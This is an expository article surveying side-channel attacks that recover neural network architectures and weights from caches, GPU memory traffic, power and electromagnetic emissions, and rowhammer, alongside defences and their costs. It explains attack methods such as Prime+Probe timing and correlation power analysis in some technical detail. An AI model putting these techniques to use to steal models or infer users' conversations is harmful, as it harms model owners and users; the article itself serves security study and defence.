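# Side-channel extraction of neural network architectures and weights

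## What hardware can reveal about a neural network

The hardware running a neural network takes a certain time to compute, draws a varying amount of power, gives off weak radio waves and moves data between chips. A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation from which someone can infer secret information. Since about 2018, researchers have used side channels to recover the structure of neural networks running on ordinary processors, graphics chips (GPUs) and small embedded devices. In smaller experiments, they have also recovered some of the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Companies pay for data, expertise and computing to produce these weights, and anyone who obtains them through a side channel avoids that expense.

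In side-channel extraction, an attacker measures the hardware while it runs a neural network and has to reconstruct the model from those measurements. Two other ways to steal a model are better known. An attacker can send the model many inputs through its query interface and train a new network on the answers, but *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the owner can limit the number of queries or make the replies less precise. An attacker can also break into the owner's computer network and copy the model file, which immediately gives a perfect copy, whatever the model's size.

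### Architecture, weights and matrix multiplication

A two-layer network that appraises houses might take three numbers as inputs: floor area, age and distance from the centre. Each of the four neurons in the first layer multiplies the three inputs by three numbers of its own, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The two neurons in the second layer do the same with the four results and output a price and an expected time to sale.

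A network's architecture is the number, types, sizes and connections of its layers. This network has three inputs followed by two fully connected layers, of sizes four and two. The designer chooses the architecture before training, and training then finds the weights, which are the numbers that, together with the architecture, determine what the network computes. This network has 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20 weights, not counting the constant that most networks also add to each sum. With different weights, the same architecture could do another task, such as grading wine.

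Nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication, which programmers call GEMM and leave to standard software libraries. The first layer's twelve weights form a grid with three rows and four columns, one column per neuron, and a batch of B houses forms a grid with B rows and three columns. Multiplying the houses by the weights gives a B × 4 grid that holds every sum the layer needs. The second layer multiplies that grid by a 4 × 2 grid of weights. Someone who learns only the dimensions of these two multiplications therefore knows the whole architecture except the fixed function, but none of the 20 weights.

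Other kinds of layer also rely on matrix multiplication. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides small square filters across a picture. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) explains that libraries commonly flatten each filter into one row of a matrix, so a layer with filters of R × R pixels and D input channels has rows of D × R² numbers. An attacker who knows the matrix's dimensions and the number of input channels can therefore work out the filter size. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), gives the example of a 64 × 576 filter matrix with 64 input channels, which has 576 / 64 = 9 numbers per channel and so uses 3 × 3 filters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also multiply their inputs by large matrices of fixed weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues,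 2026) reports that matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic and most of the running time in deep networks, so it largely determines what an attacker can measure.

### Side channels began with cipher keys

The methods come from attacks on cryptography in the 1990s. Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed how to find a secret key by timing the computer that used it. The computer worked through the key bit by bit and did an extra multiplication whenever a bit was 1. The time this multiplication took varied slightly with the message. An attacker who already had the first few bits could guess the next one, calculate how long the resulting step would take for each message, and subtract that from the measured times. If the guess was correct, the remaining times varied less from message to message. With 250 timings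 on a 120-megahertz Pentium, this test picked the correct guess over a wrong one about 88 percent of the time. The attacker could reuse the same timings for the next bit.

Three years later, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's *Differential Power Analysis* used measurements of power consumption instead of time. A trace is one recording of a device's power consumption while it runs. A single trace from a smart card running the DES cipher showed all 16 rounds to the naked eye, because different instructions draw different amounts of power. Power consumption also varies with the data being processed, but these variations are finer and often smaller than the noise. To detect them, the attacker guesses a few bits of the key and uses the guess to predict one intermediate bit in each of, say, a thousand encryptions. The attacker then sorts the traces into two groups by the predicted bit and subtracts one group's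 average from the other's. The right guess leaves spikes in the difference, while a wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun reported extracting keys from almost 50 products in this way.

Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues noted in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (1998) that a side channel can reveal the operations a device performs instead of the values it uses. This distinction matters a great deal for neural networks.

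### Why architecture leaks more easily than weights

For a given architecture and input size, a standard library performs the same multiplications in the same order whatever the weights are. A bigger layer takes longer and accesses more memory, and a deeper network repeats the pattern more times. Running time, memory traffic and the coarse shape of a power trace depend on the order and size of these operations, so they reveal information about the architecture. Sometimes a single trace is enough to infer it.

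In *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker can often count layers by eye on a simple processor, but that this often fails on GPUs and reconfigurable chips, which do many things at once. Similar designs also produce similar traces. In their own measurements, a filter of 1 × 4 pixels looked almost the same as one of 2 × 2, apart from a slight difference in timing. Every architecture attack in the review also assumed that the target followed some common design. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it makes the attacks weakest on unusual designs, which a company might most want to hide.

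Weights are harder to extract because multiplying by 0.31 normally takes the same instruction, the same memory addresses and the same time as multiplying by −0.74. The two weights have different bit patterns, though, which slightly change the energy the chip's circuits use when one value replaces another. An attacker needs a signal that depends on the data, and many traces of it recorded with different known inputs. The usual method, correlation power analysis (CPA), predicts the signal for each possible value of a weight and checks how well the prediction correlates with the measured traces. CPA needs varied data, because if a layer receives nearly the same numbers every time, many candidate weights predict nearly the same signal. Qaiss and colleagues found that the data tends to become less varied deeper in a network.

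Hardware tends to reveal a network's operations more readily than its values, but some chips expose values too. They save time by not storing results that equal zero, so the amount of memory traffic depends on the values. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on such a chip that recovered weights from memory traffic alone, even though the memory's contents were encrypted. The attack worked by choosing inputs and observing when results changed between zero and non-zero.

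### Three positions for an attacker

A co-located attacker runs a program on the same physical machine as the victim's model, for example on a rented cloud server. The two programs share hardware, such as the processor's cache (a small, fast memory), so the attacker can tell what the victim has been using from delays in their own program. Yan and colleagues assumed their attacker could run code on the same processor chip and study the software libraries the victim used, but knew nothing beforehand about the network. Their attack targeted only the architecture, as did DeepSniffer, a GPU attack from the same year.

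Software can sometimes read physical signals as well. GPUs report their own power use and temperature, and *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) collected these readings without administrator rights while transformers ran. Its classifier identified the model's family with over 89 percent accuracy on average, and in the tests it always got the numbers of layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer) right. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's power, because the classifier had trained on traces from the same models it was tested on and so only had to recognise known designs rather than work out unknown ones.

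Giving each customer a separate GPU does not prevent every leak. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on one GPU that timed its own reads from the server's main memory. These reads slowed down when a model on another GPU was writing there. The delays were enough to estimate the length of a language model's replies very closely (a rank correlation of 0.99) and often to tell whether it had refused a request. This exposes information about users' conversations but not the model's weights. The method also depended on steady traffic to main memory, and a production serving system that sent its data in bursts showed no usable signal.

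An attacker can measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation with an instrument placed near it. A 2024 review by Horváth and colleagues gives the example of a hospital employee who fixes a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal the model inside. The attacks they reviewed assume that the device has no countermeasures and that the attacker owns an identical one to practise on. The best-known attack of this type is CSI NN, created by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues. Their paper *SCA Strikes Back* (2022) reports recovering layers, neurons, activation functions and weights from a small device by feeding it known random inputs. The probe is usually right at the chip, although the *Kraken* experiments picked up some leakage from a GPU running a language model from 100 centimetres away, through glass.

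The remaining position is a tap on a bus, the wiring that carries data between components. Even if the data is encrypted, the addresses may not be, and they reveal a good deal about the network's structure. One layer writes its results to memory and the next layer reads them back, so a write followed by a read at the same address marks the border between two layers, and the length of each block gives the layer's size. If the data is not encrypted, an attacker may be able to read the weights themselves, since a server has to send them to its GPU before the GPU can use them. The Hermes attack of 2021 used the PCIe bus, the standard link between a server's main processor and its GPUs. Reading unencrypted data avoids most of the statistical analysis that makes weights hard to get from power or radiation.

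| Position | Access the attacker needs | What it can typically recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program on the same machine | An ordinary account on the server that runs the model; no physical contact | All or part of the architecture; sometimes the length of outputs; rarely weights |
| Instrument near the chip | Physical proximity; for weights, also known inputs and a known architecture | Architecture; with many traces, some weights of small networks |
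| Tap on a bus | Physical access to the wiring inside the machine | Architecture if the data is encrypted; possibly the weights too if it is not |

### Degrees of success

The most modest successful attacks only shorten the list of candidate architectures. Cache Telepathy cut the possibilities for VGG-16, an image classifier, from more than five trillion to 16. The shorter list helps an attacker who wants to imitate the model by querying it. The attacker collects the model's answers, picks an architecture, and trains a network on the answers, then tries another architecture if the result is poor. Yan and colleagues note that each round can take hours to days, so testing 16 candidates is practical but testing trillions is not.

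Finding the exact architecture removes the repetition and has other uses. A competitor learns design choices that the owner may have spent years on. If the owner used a public model with public weights, the attacker can download the same one. An attacker who wants to fool the model can build a substitute and practise on it. Chaudhuri and colleagues used partial knowledge of the architecture to build substitutes for image models, and inputs crafted to mislead the substitutes also misled the originals about 93 percent of the time. Attackers also need the architecture to recover the weights. An attacker using CPA has to predict the intermediate sums in the right order, which is impossible without knowing which sums the network computes. Every weight attack in the 2024 review either recovered the architecture first or took it as given. A mistake in the architecture, such as reading a rectangular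 filter as a square one, can ruin every later step.

A thief who wants to sell the service or avoid paying for it normally needs only a functional copy, which performs about as well as the original with somewhat different weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates this motive from reconnaissance, where the thief uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original. A copy made for reconnaissance should make the same mistakes as the original, not just match its accuracy. Some thieves need only a fraction of the weights. Many developers adapt a freely available model by changing a small set of weights, and the *Kraken* paper observes that only this set is then secret.

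An exact copy has the same weights as the original, bit for bit, so it behaves identically and any flaw an attacker finds in it is also in the original. Queries alone can never establish that a copy is exact, because different weights can produce the same answers. In the house-price network, doubling the three weights that lead into a first-layer neuron and halving the two that lead out of it would leave every answer unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues use this argument to show that an attacker who has only inputs and outputs can at best find one of a large family of equivalent networks. A side channel does not have this limit in principle, because the chip handles the actual weights.

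In practice, the last step takes a very large number of measurements. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements of an eight-layer image classifier. About 5,000 traces were enough to make a functional copy, but 150,000 were too few to recover every weight exactly. Real measurements are noisy, and published attacks have mostly recovered a small number of weights from the early layers of small networks. As of November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from such a device.

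## Recovering the architecture: Cache Telepathy and DeepSniffer

In Cache Telepathy, the attacker's program shares the processor's last-level cache with the victim's neural network but cannot read the victim's memory. Reads from the cache are much faster than reads from main memory, so the attacker can time their own reads to find out what the victim has just used.

Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe are the two standard methods of doing this. Flush+Reload works when the attacker and the victim share some memory, such as a single copy of a math library that the operating system keeps for both. The attacker removes a small piece of the library's code from the cache, waits, and reads it again. If the read is fast, the victim ran that code in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The attacker fills one part of the cache with their own data, waits,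 and reads the data again. Slow reads mean that the victim used memory that maps to the same part of the cache, which pushed out some of the attacker's data.

Yan and colleagues consider Prime+Probe more practical than Flush+Reload because most cloud providers switch off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload depends on. Prime+Probe is much noisier, though, so they used the regularity of matrix multiplication to filter out the noise. A real call to the library touches the same code many times in a row and recurs at steady intervals, so they discarded signals that were too short or badly timed.

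### Counting blocks

The matrices in a large layer do not fit in the cache, so libraries cut them into blocks that do. A library copies one block at a time into a buffer and does as much work as possible with it before fetching the next, which reduces how often it has to fetch the same numbers from main memory. A bigger matrix takes more blocks. Yan and colleagues attacked two libraries, OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL. OpenBLAS's block sizes are constants in its public source code. MKL is closed source, but they worked out its block sizes by feeding it larger and larger matrices until the number of blocks went up by one.

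An attacker who detects each run of the copying code can estimate the matrix size by counting the blocks, then refine the estimate by timing them. OpenBLAS makes the last two blocks equal in size and shorter than the others, instead of leaving one tiny block at the end. Suppose a full block has 512 rows, and the attacker counts five blocks, the last two of which each take three quarters of the usual time. The matrix then has 3 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 2,304 rows. Multiplying two matrices involves three dimensions, which the library handles in nested loops, so the attacker repeats this kind of calculation for each loop.

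The 64 by 576 filter matrix in the earlier example comes from the second convolutional layer of VGG-16. The matrix has one row per filter, so the layer has 64 filters. The attacker gets the number of input channels, also 64, from the previous layer's output matrix, which has one row per channel. Dividing 576 by 64 gives 9 weights per channel in each filter, or 3 by 3 if the filters are square. The attacker has to assume this, since the matrix would be the same size for any filter shape with the same area, just as 2 by 4 and 1 by 8 filters look the same, but designers nearly always use square filters.

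The attack recovers other parts of the architecture from what happens between multiplications. If a layer's input is smaller than the previous layer's output, the network has shrunk the picture in between, either by pooling (merging neighbouring pixels) or by sliding the filters in larger steps. The attack cannot distinguish the two. ResNet-50, the second network Yan and colleagues tested, also has shortcuts that add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's. The addition lengthens the pause before the next multiplication, and the two outputs must have the same dimensions, which narrows down where the shortcut starts.

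The timing trick fails when a dimension is no more than two blocks long, because there is no full block to compare with the short ones. The attacker gets only a range, as happened in many of ResNet-50's layers. The conventions of network design can often narrow that range. In one case the measurements put a dimension between 524 and 1,536, and the previous layer's output measured 3,072. Pooling divides the size by a square number, and only division by 4 gives a result within the range. That result is 768, compared with a true value of 784.

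### How far the search shrank

Yan and colleagues reported their results as the number of architectures left to try. For their starting figures, they assumed that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and of what type. They allowed 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter sizes for each convolutional layer, or 352 combinations. They counted five distinct kinds of convolutional layer in VGG-16, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², possible architectures. The figure for ResNet-50 is much larger because that network has more distinct layers and there are many ways of connecting them.

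| Candidate architectures | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | More than 5.4 × 10¹² | More than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either method | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

These figures are from the 2020 conference paper; the 2018 preprint gives different ones. The bottom row matters most for a real cloud, where the attacker would probably have to use Prime+Probe. MKL handles small matrices in a single loop without copying, and Prime+Probe picked up nothing useful from it. Switching libraries was enough to make an otherwise successful attack on ResNet-50 infeasible.

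Yan and colleagues also estimate the cost of training the remaining candidates. If each takes two days on a GPU rented at $3 an hour, trying all 16 versions of VGG-16 costs about $2,000 and all 512 versions of ResNet-50 about $74,000. With MKL and Flush+Reload, the cost for ResNet-50 rises to more than $884,000.

Yan and colleagues ran the experiments on a four-core desktop workstation, with the attacker and the victim as two programs under one operating system and the network using a single thread. They relied on earlier research for the step of getting a program onto the victim's machine in a public cloud. Their attack required the victim to run the network on a CPU, which was common for finished models at the time, and to use a library the attacker could study beforehand.

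None of this exposes the weights. Timing a read shows whether the victim accessed a piece of memory, but not the value stored there. The victim also reads the weights in the same order whatever their values, so the order doesn't reveal them either.

### DeepSniffer and the traffic of a GPU

Block counting is hard to apply to GPUs. GPU libraries have several ways of computing a convolution and may use a different one for each layer, or even for the same layer at different times. One layer can turn into several kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, so even finding where a layer begins is hard. In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu, Liang and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise layers from the memory traffic they cause, instead of using exact formulas.

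DeepSniffer treats architecture recovery as a kind of speech recognition. A speech recogniser takes in a stream of often ambiguous sounds and chooses the most likely sentence, based partly on which words tend to follow each other. DeepSniffer's input is a stream of kernels. For each kernel, the attacker records how long it ran and how much memory it read and wrote. The model estimates the probability that the kernel belongs to a convolution, a pooling step or one of five other layer types, then picks the most likely overall sequence. It was trained on 8,500 randomly generated networks, so the attacker does not need to know which family of designs the victim's network belongs to.

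The order of layers helped a lot in identifying them. A model that classified each kernel separately got about 30 percent wrong on average, and more than half in deep networks. Taking context into account cut the error rate by roughly two thirds. For instance, designers rarely put a fully connected layer straight after a convolution, because two linear steps in a row achieve little.

After recovering the sequence of layers, the attacker works out how they connect. An attacker who sees the memory addresses can match each read to the earlier write at the same address to find branches and shortcuts. With only the volume of traffic, the attacker can reconstruct only simple chains of layers. The attacker estimates the layer sizes last, and these are the least certain. Hu and colleagues estimated them from the traffic of ReLU steps, which set negative values to zero and fetch nearly all their input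 from memory. When several sizes fitted, they picked one at random.

DeepSniffer measures error as the number of layer insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers. The error was 1.7 percent for VGG-19 and 2 percent for AlexNet, both simple chains. With address information, it was 4 percent for ResNet-34, just under 7 percent for ResNet-152 and 14.4 percent for NASNet, an irregular design produced by automated search. These figures cover the types and order of layers, not their sizes.

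Hu and colleagues considered an attacker with physical access to a device, such as a self-driving car's computer, who taps the memory bus and the PCIe bus. The tap would need only addresses and timings, so encrypting the data would not stop it. They emulated the tap on an Nvidia K40 instead of building one, using the GPU's performance counters, which are built-in meters for tuning programs. A real tap would probably give messier data. When they added random errors of up to 30 percent to the measurements, the average error rate rose from 8 to 16 percent, which suggests that the method would still work, but less accurately.

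DeepSniffer then tested whether an imperfectly extracted architecture would help an attacker alter pictures so that ResNet-18, an image classifier, gave a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. The attacker develops the altered pictures on substitute networks and then tries them on the target. Between 14.6 and 25.5 percent of the attacks succeeded with substitutes from other families of designs, compared with 75.9 percent with substitutes built from the extracted architecture. Larger members of the ResNet family reached 43 percent without any extraction, so for a popular design, an attacker who happened to guess the right family would already have closed a good part of the gap.

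### Shared GPUs since 2025

Chaudhuri and colleagues note that newer Nvidia GPUs often disable performance counters or reserve them for administrators, which has made some older attacks impractical. Their own attack, Energon, uses power and temperature readings instead. It worked on transformers, but mostly small ones. The largest of the eight language models had about three billion parameters, and all eight had the separate encoder and decoder typical of translation systems, unlike most chatbots. The classifier got perfect scores for layers and attention heads, but it only had to choose between two known models in one family and among four in another. Nvidia responded that customers with sensitive workloads should turn off the power and temperature readings.

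Research on the links between GPUs has revealed even less about architecture. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measured traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between the GPUs in a server. It used delays and traffic counters to identify which of 18 programs, some of them deep-learning models, was running, with about 97.8 percent accuracy. The attacker must have already profiled the program, so this method does not reveal the architecture of an unknown model. The paper tested P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and left newer versions of NVLink for later work.

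One attack does identify large language models on modern hardware. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module and automatically moves frequently used data from main memory to the GPU. Cloud providers can split the GPU into partitions for different customers, a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), but the same software handles these moves for every partition. A spy in one partition can trigger its own moves and time them, and they take longer when a neighbour is keeping the software busy. The attack used the pattern of delays to distinguish between several language models with around 90 percent accuracy and to estimate the length of the text being processed to within 4.6 tokens (word fragments) on average. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported this to Nvidia, which replied that it did not consider the leak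 a security issue because the information was too coarse.

Nvidia has a point about model theft. Picking a model from a list of known ones is much easier than what Hu and colleagues attempted, and the 2025 and 2026 attacks do not reconstruct a language model that the attacker has never seen. Side-channel attacks may threaten users more than model owners. A language model looks up each word it processes in a table, so the memory address it reads depends on the word but not on the values of the weights. *I Know What You Said* (2025) used the processor cache to exploit this on locally run models and reconstructed their replies with an average similarity of 94.8 percent to the real text.

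### What an architecture is worth

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) is an exception to the rule that co-located software cannot recover the weights. It used rowhammer, a flaw that lets a program disturb a row of memory cells by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly. Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits stored next to it. The attacker gets the victim's weights placed beside a weak cell in the attacker's own memory, and learns a bit of a weight from whether that cell flips. Against ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights of 8 bits each, this recovered about 90 percent of the most significant bits, which give each weight's sign. It took 10 days, or 17 if the attacker also collected as many of the other bits as possible. The attacker then filled in the missing information by training on about 8 percent of the original data. The copy classified about 89 percent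 of test images correctly, compared with 93 percent for the original. The attacker had to know the architecture in advance, and the test machine used an older type of memory, DDR3.

The same experiment provides a rare measure of how much an architecture helps by itself. For comparison, Rakin and colleagues trained a network with the right architecture and the same 8 percent of the data, but no stolen bits, and it reached 73 percent accuracy. On a harder task with 100 kinds of image, the architecture alone gave 33 percent and adding the stolen bits raised this to 60, compared with 70 for the original. On German traffic signs, the architecture alone gave almost 99 percent, but that task is so easy that stolen bits could add little. The attacker in this experiment could not query the victim. An attacker with query access would presumably do better.

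VGG and ResNet are published designs, as is the architecture of any language model with publicly downloadable weights. When a model uses one of these designs, the only secret about its architecture is which one the owner chose. Knowing this can still help an attacker fool the model or find its public weights, but a competitor gains very little. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that the most downloaded transformers share a core set of architectural settings, such as the numbers of layers and attention heads, so a competitor could try the common values.

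A company that keeps its architecture secret has more to lose, but the thief would still have to train the model. The $2,000 search for VGG-16 makes sense because each attempt costs about $144. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training models such as GPT-4, and at that price even two candidates would be too expensive to try. The thief would also need comparable training data, which memory traffic does not reveal.

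### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence against co-located attackers is to run the model on a dedicated machine. This blocks Cache Telepathy, but the operator pays for capacity that sits idle when demand is low. The whole server has to be dedicated, not just the GPU, because Song and colleagues picked up signals between separate GPUs through the main memory they shared. Large AI companies that fill entire servers with a single model already have this protection as a side effect. It does not stop an attacker with physical access.

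Where customers do share a machine, the provider can partition the cache. Intel processors have a feature that reserves parts of the last-level cache for particular programs, so the attacker and the victim can no longer push out each other's data, but each program then has less cache. Researchers have also proposed more secure cache designs. Yan and colleagues expected these to slow programs down moderately, but they would require new chips.

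MIG applies the same idea to GPUs but has not yet closed every gap. PAGE404 worked across MIG partitions because they still shared some hardware counters and driver software. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the cache partitioning itself. Having programs take turns on a whole GPU is not safe either, because *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the way the GPU switches between them. Nvidia's documentation presents MIG as part of the foundation for confidential computing, the hardware features that shield a workload from the machine's operator. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of that technology, notes that nobody has systematically studied how much the memory accesses of transformers leak inside such protected environments.

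Disguising the access pattern would also help against physical attackers, but it hurts performance. Giving up blocks would hide the matrix sizes from Cache Telepathy but make the library much slower. Simplifying the blocks would slow it less, but Yan and colleagues thought this would make the attack only slightly harder. Oblivious RAM, a technique from cryptography, hides which addresses a program actually uses, but Hu and colleagues estimated that it can multiply memory traffic by up to ten. They judged this impractical because GPUs running neural networks are often short of memory bandwidth already. Random dummy reads and writes would add less traffic, but their model tolerated noise too well for this to help much. They thought it more promising to have kernels read results they do not need, to fake the pattern that reveals the connections, but they did not test the idea.

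## Recovering the weights: CSI NN and later electromagnetic attacks

Cache Telepathy and DeepSniffer did not recover the weights. Doing so requires a signal that depends on the data being processed, such as a chip's electromagnetic radiation. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used this radiation to reconstruct small neural networks on two microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers in devices such as fitness trackers.

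CSI NN assumes an attacker who has physical access to the device but does not initially know the network's architecture. Batina and colleagues opened the chip packages to get a clearer signal. They argued that better antennas would make this unnecessary, but did not test the idea.

### Timing and visible patterns

Each neuron finishes its calculation with an activation function, and an attacker can identify the function by how long it takes. On the simpler of the two chips, ReLU took about 6 microseconds, since it only has to check whether a number is negative. Softmax, which turns a network's final outputs into probabilities, took about 814. The S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh were harder to tell apart because they averaged 189 and 185 microseconds. But tanh sometimes took only 52 microseconds, while sigmoid always took at least 152, and their times varied differently with the input.

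Each neuron appears in the trace as a row of similar bursts, one per multiplication, followed by the activation function, which looks different, so an attacker can count the neurons by eye. The borders between layers are harder to see because every layer consists of the same steps. To find them, Batina and colleagues tried to recover a neuron's weights twice, once assuming that it received the same inputs as the neurons before it and once assuming that it received their outputs. The wrong assumption gave a lower correlation.

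### Correlation power analysis by hand

CPA works in the same way on radiation as on power consumption. Suppose the secret weight is 3, and the chip's signal gets stronger with the number of 1s in the binary number it is storing. The attacker feeds in 1, 2, 3 and 5, and calculates what the chip would store for each candidate weight:

| Input | True weight 3 | Candidate 5 | Candidate 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
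| 1 | 3 = 11 (two 1s) | 5 = 101 (two) | 6 = 110 (two) |
| 2 | 6 = 110 (two) | 10 = 1010 (two) | 12 = 1100 (two) |
| 3 | 9 = 1001 (two) | 15 = 1111 (four) | 18 = 10010 (two) |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 (four) | 25 = 11001 (three) | 30 = 11110 (four) |

The measured signal is equally strong for the first three inputs and stronger for the last. Candidate 5 predicts a different pattern, and its correlation with the signal is only about 0.17 (1 is a perfect match). Candidate 3 matches perfectly, but so does candidate 6, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. More traces would not help, since 3 and 6 predict the same number of 1s for every whole-number input.

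A neuron also adds each product to a running sum, which can break the tie. If the sum is already 1, weight 3 takes it to 4, 7, 10 and 16, which in binary contain one, three, two and one 1s. Candidate 6 takes it to 7, 13, 19 and 31, which contain three, three, three and five. The correlation between the two predictions is now about −0.52, so the attacker can easily tell them apart.

The same look-alikes appear in real attacks. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a weight of 1.43 from a microcontroller, correct in all 32 bits. In one run, the true value ranked above its 1,024 nearest neighbours after 7 traces, but above every other candidate only after 446. The strongest of those other candidates were fractions of the true value, such as a half and a quarter. When they repeated the attack on random selections of traces, 171 were enough for a 99 percent success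 rate. They had first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board to learn its signal, and they attacked only the first weight of the first layer.

CSI NN recovered weights less precisely, to within roughly 0.01, using about 1,000 traces on the simpler chip and twice as many on the other. In one case it found 0.890625 instead of 0.89. Errors this small hardly affected accuracy, so the recovered networks were functional copies of the originals. A network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each recognised 98.16 percent of handwritten digits correctly, and its copy 98.15 percent. For a small image classifier, accuracy dropped from 78.47 to 78.11 percent, although recovering its weights took up to 50,000 traces.

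### From microcontrollers to GPUs

A microcontroller does one multiplication at a time, so each appears at its own point in the trace. Faster chips do many at once, so the signals overlap. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) built a small neural-network processor on a reconfigurable chip and measured the whole chip's power consumption while varying how many neurons it computed in parallel. With a single unit running, they could recover weights from about 20,000 traces. With eight or more, they recovered no correct weights from 100,000 traces. An attacker needs a probe that picks up signals from only a small part of such a chip.

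*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, describes the first attack to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The attack targeted two Nvidia Jetson boards, small GPU computers for products such as cameras and robots. A GPU cannot add up all of a filter's products in one step, so it keeps a running sum and adds one or a few products at a time. An attacker who knows the sum so far can guess the next weight, calculate the new sum, and predict how many bits flip when it replaces the old one. The order of the additions depends on Nvidia's closed-source software, so Horvath and colleagues worked it out from the compiled code. They also used a device with known weights to find out when each weight affected the signal.

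On the older board, which used 16-bit weights, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. This took up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording, plus about six minutes of computing per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although the work is easy to split across machines. The attack on the newer board, which used 8-bit weights, needed only about 300,000 traces on average but did not get past the first layer. In later layers, the GPU adds four products in one step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Setting three of the four inputs to zero avoids this, but that is much harder when the inputs come from an earlier layer. The researchers judged that extracting a full model was beyond their own computing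 resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

The *Kraken* attack of 2026 targeted Tensor Cores, the circuits in newer GPUs that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Language models rely heavily on them. Tensor Cores multiply the same weight by 16 different inputs simultaneously. BarraCUDA would have treated 15 of those multiplications as noise, but Horvath and colleagues predicted the combined signal of all 16. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again by setting three of every four inputs to zero. *Kraken* reports the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA's own average for 8-bit weights on the same model of board was about 300,000, so the main advance was attacking more difficult hardware. A filter also reuses each weight as it slides across a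 picture, and by combining three of these uses, the attack found one weight after 10,000 traces.

Horvath and colleagues then tried to recover weights from a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on a consumer GPU and placed an antenna 100 centimetres away, behind glass. They recorded 2 million traces and targeted one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 candidates. The true weight ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Some information about the weights therefore travels that far, but Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting it is not yet practical.

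Without knowing the seven neighbours, an attacker would also have to guess their combined contribution, giving up to 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, possibilities per weight. The attacker would also have to keep the other inputs constant while varying one. This is difficult with language models because they turn each word into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so a user cannot set those numbers individually.

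Attackers can recover a network's architecture from much further away than its weights. In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues identified the types and settings of a network's layers from several metres away, and in one test from two metres through an office wall. They used the GPU's memory clock, whose radiation is strong and rises and falls with memory traffic.

### Simulating the theft of a whole network

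Batina and colleagues argued that their attack scales linearly: a network with twice as many weights takes twice as much work, and the attacker can reuse the same traces throughout. Qaiss and colleagues tested whether this holds for complete, trained networks. They simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and can see exactly how many bits flip at each step, with no noise at all. Such an attacker would need fewer than ten traces to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher. Neural networks took far more:

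| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 | Functional copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 | Functional copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 | Failed near the end of the network |

The difficulty of the attack depended much more on a network's depth than on its size. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers. Within VGG-11, the number of traces needed roughly doubled with each layer, from 500 for the second to 5,000 for the fifth. The computing for the failed ResNet-18 attack alone would have cost more than $5,000. The attack did not produce an exact copy of even the smallest network.

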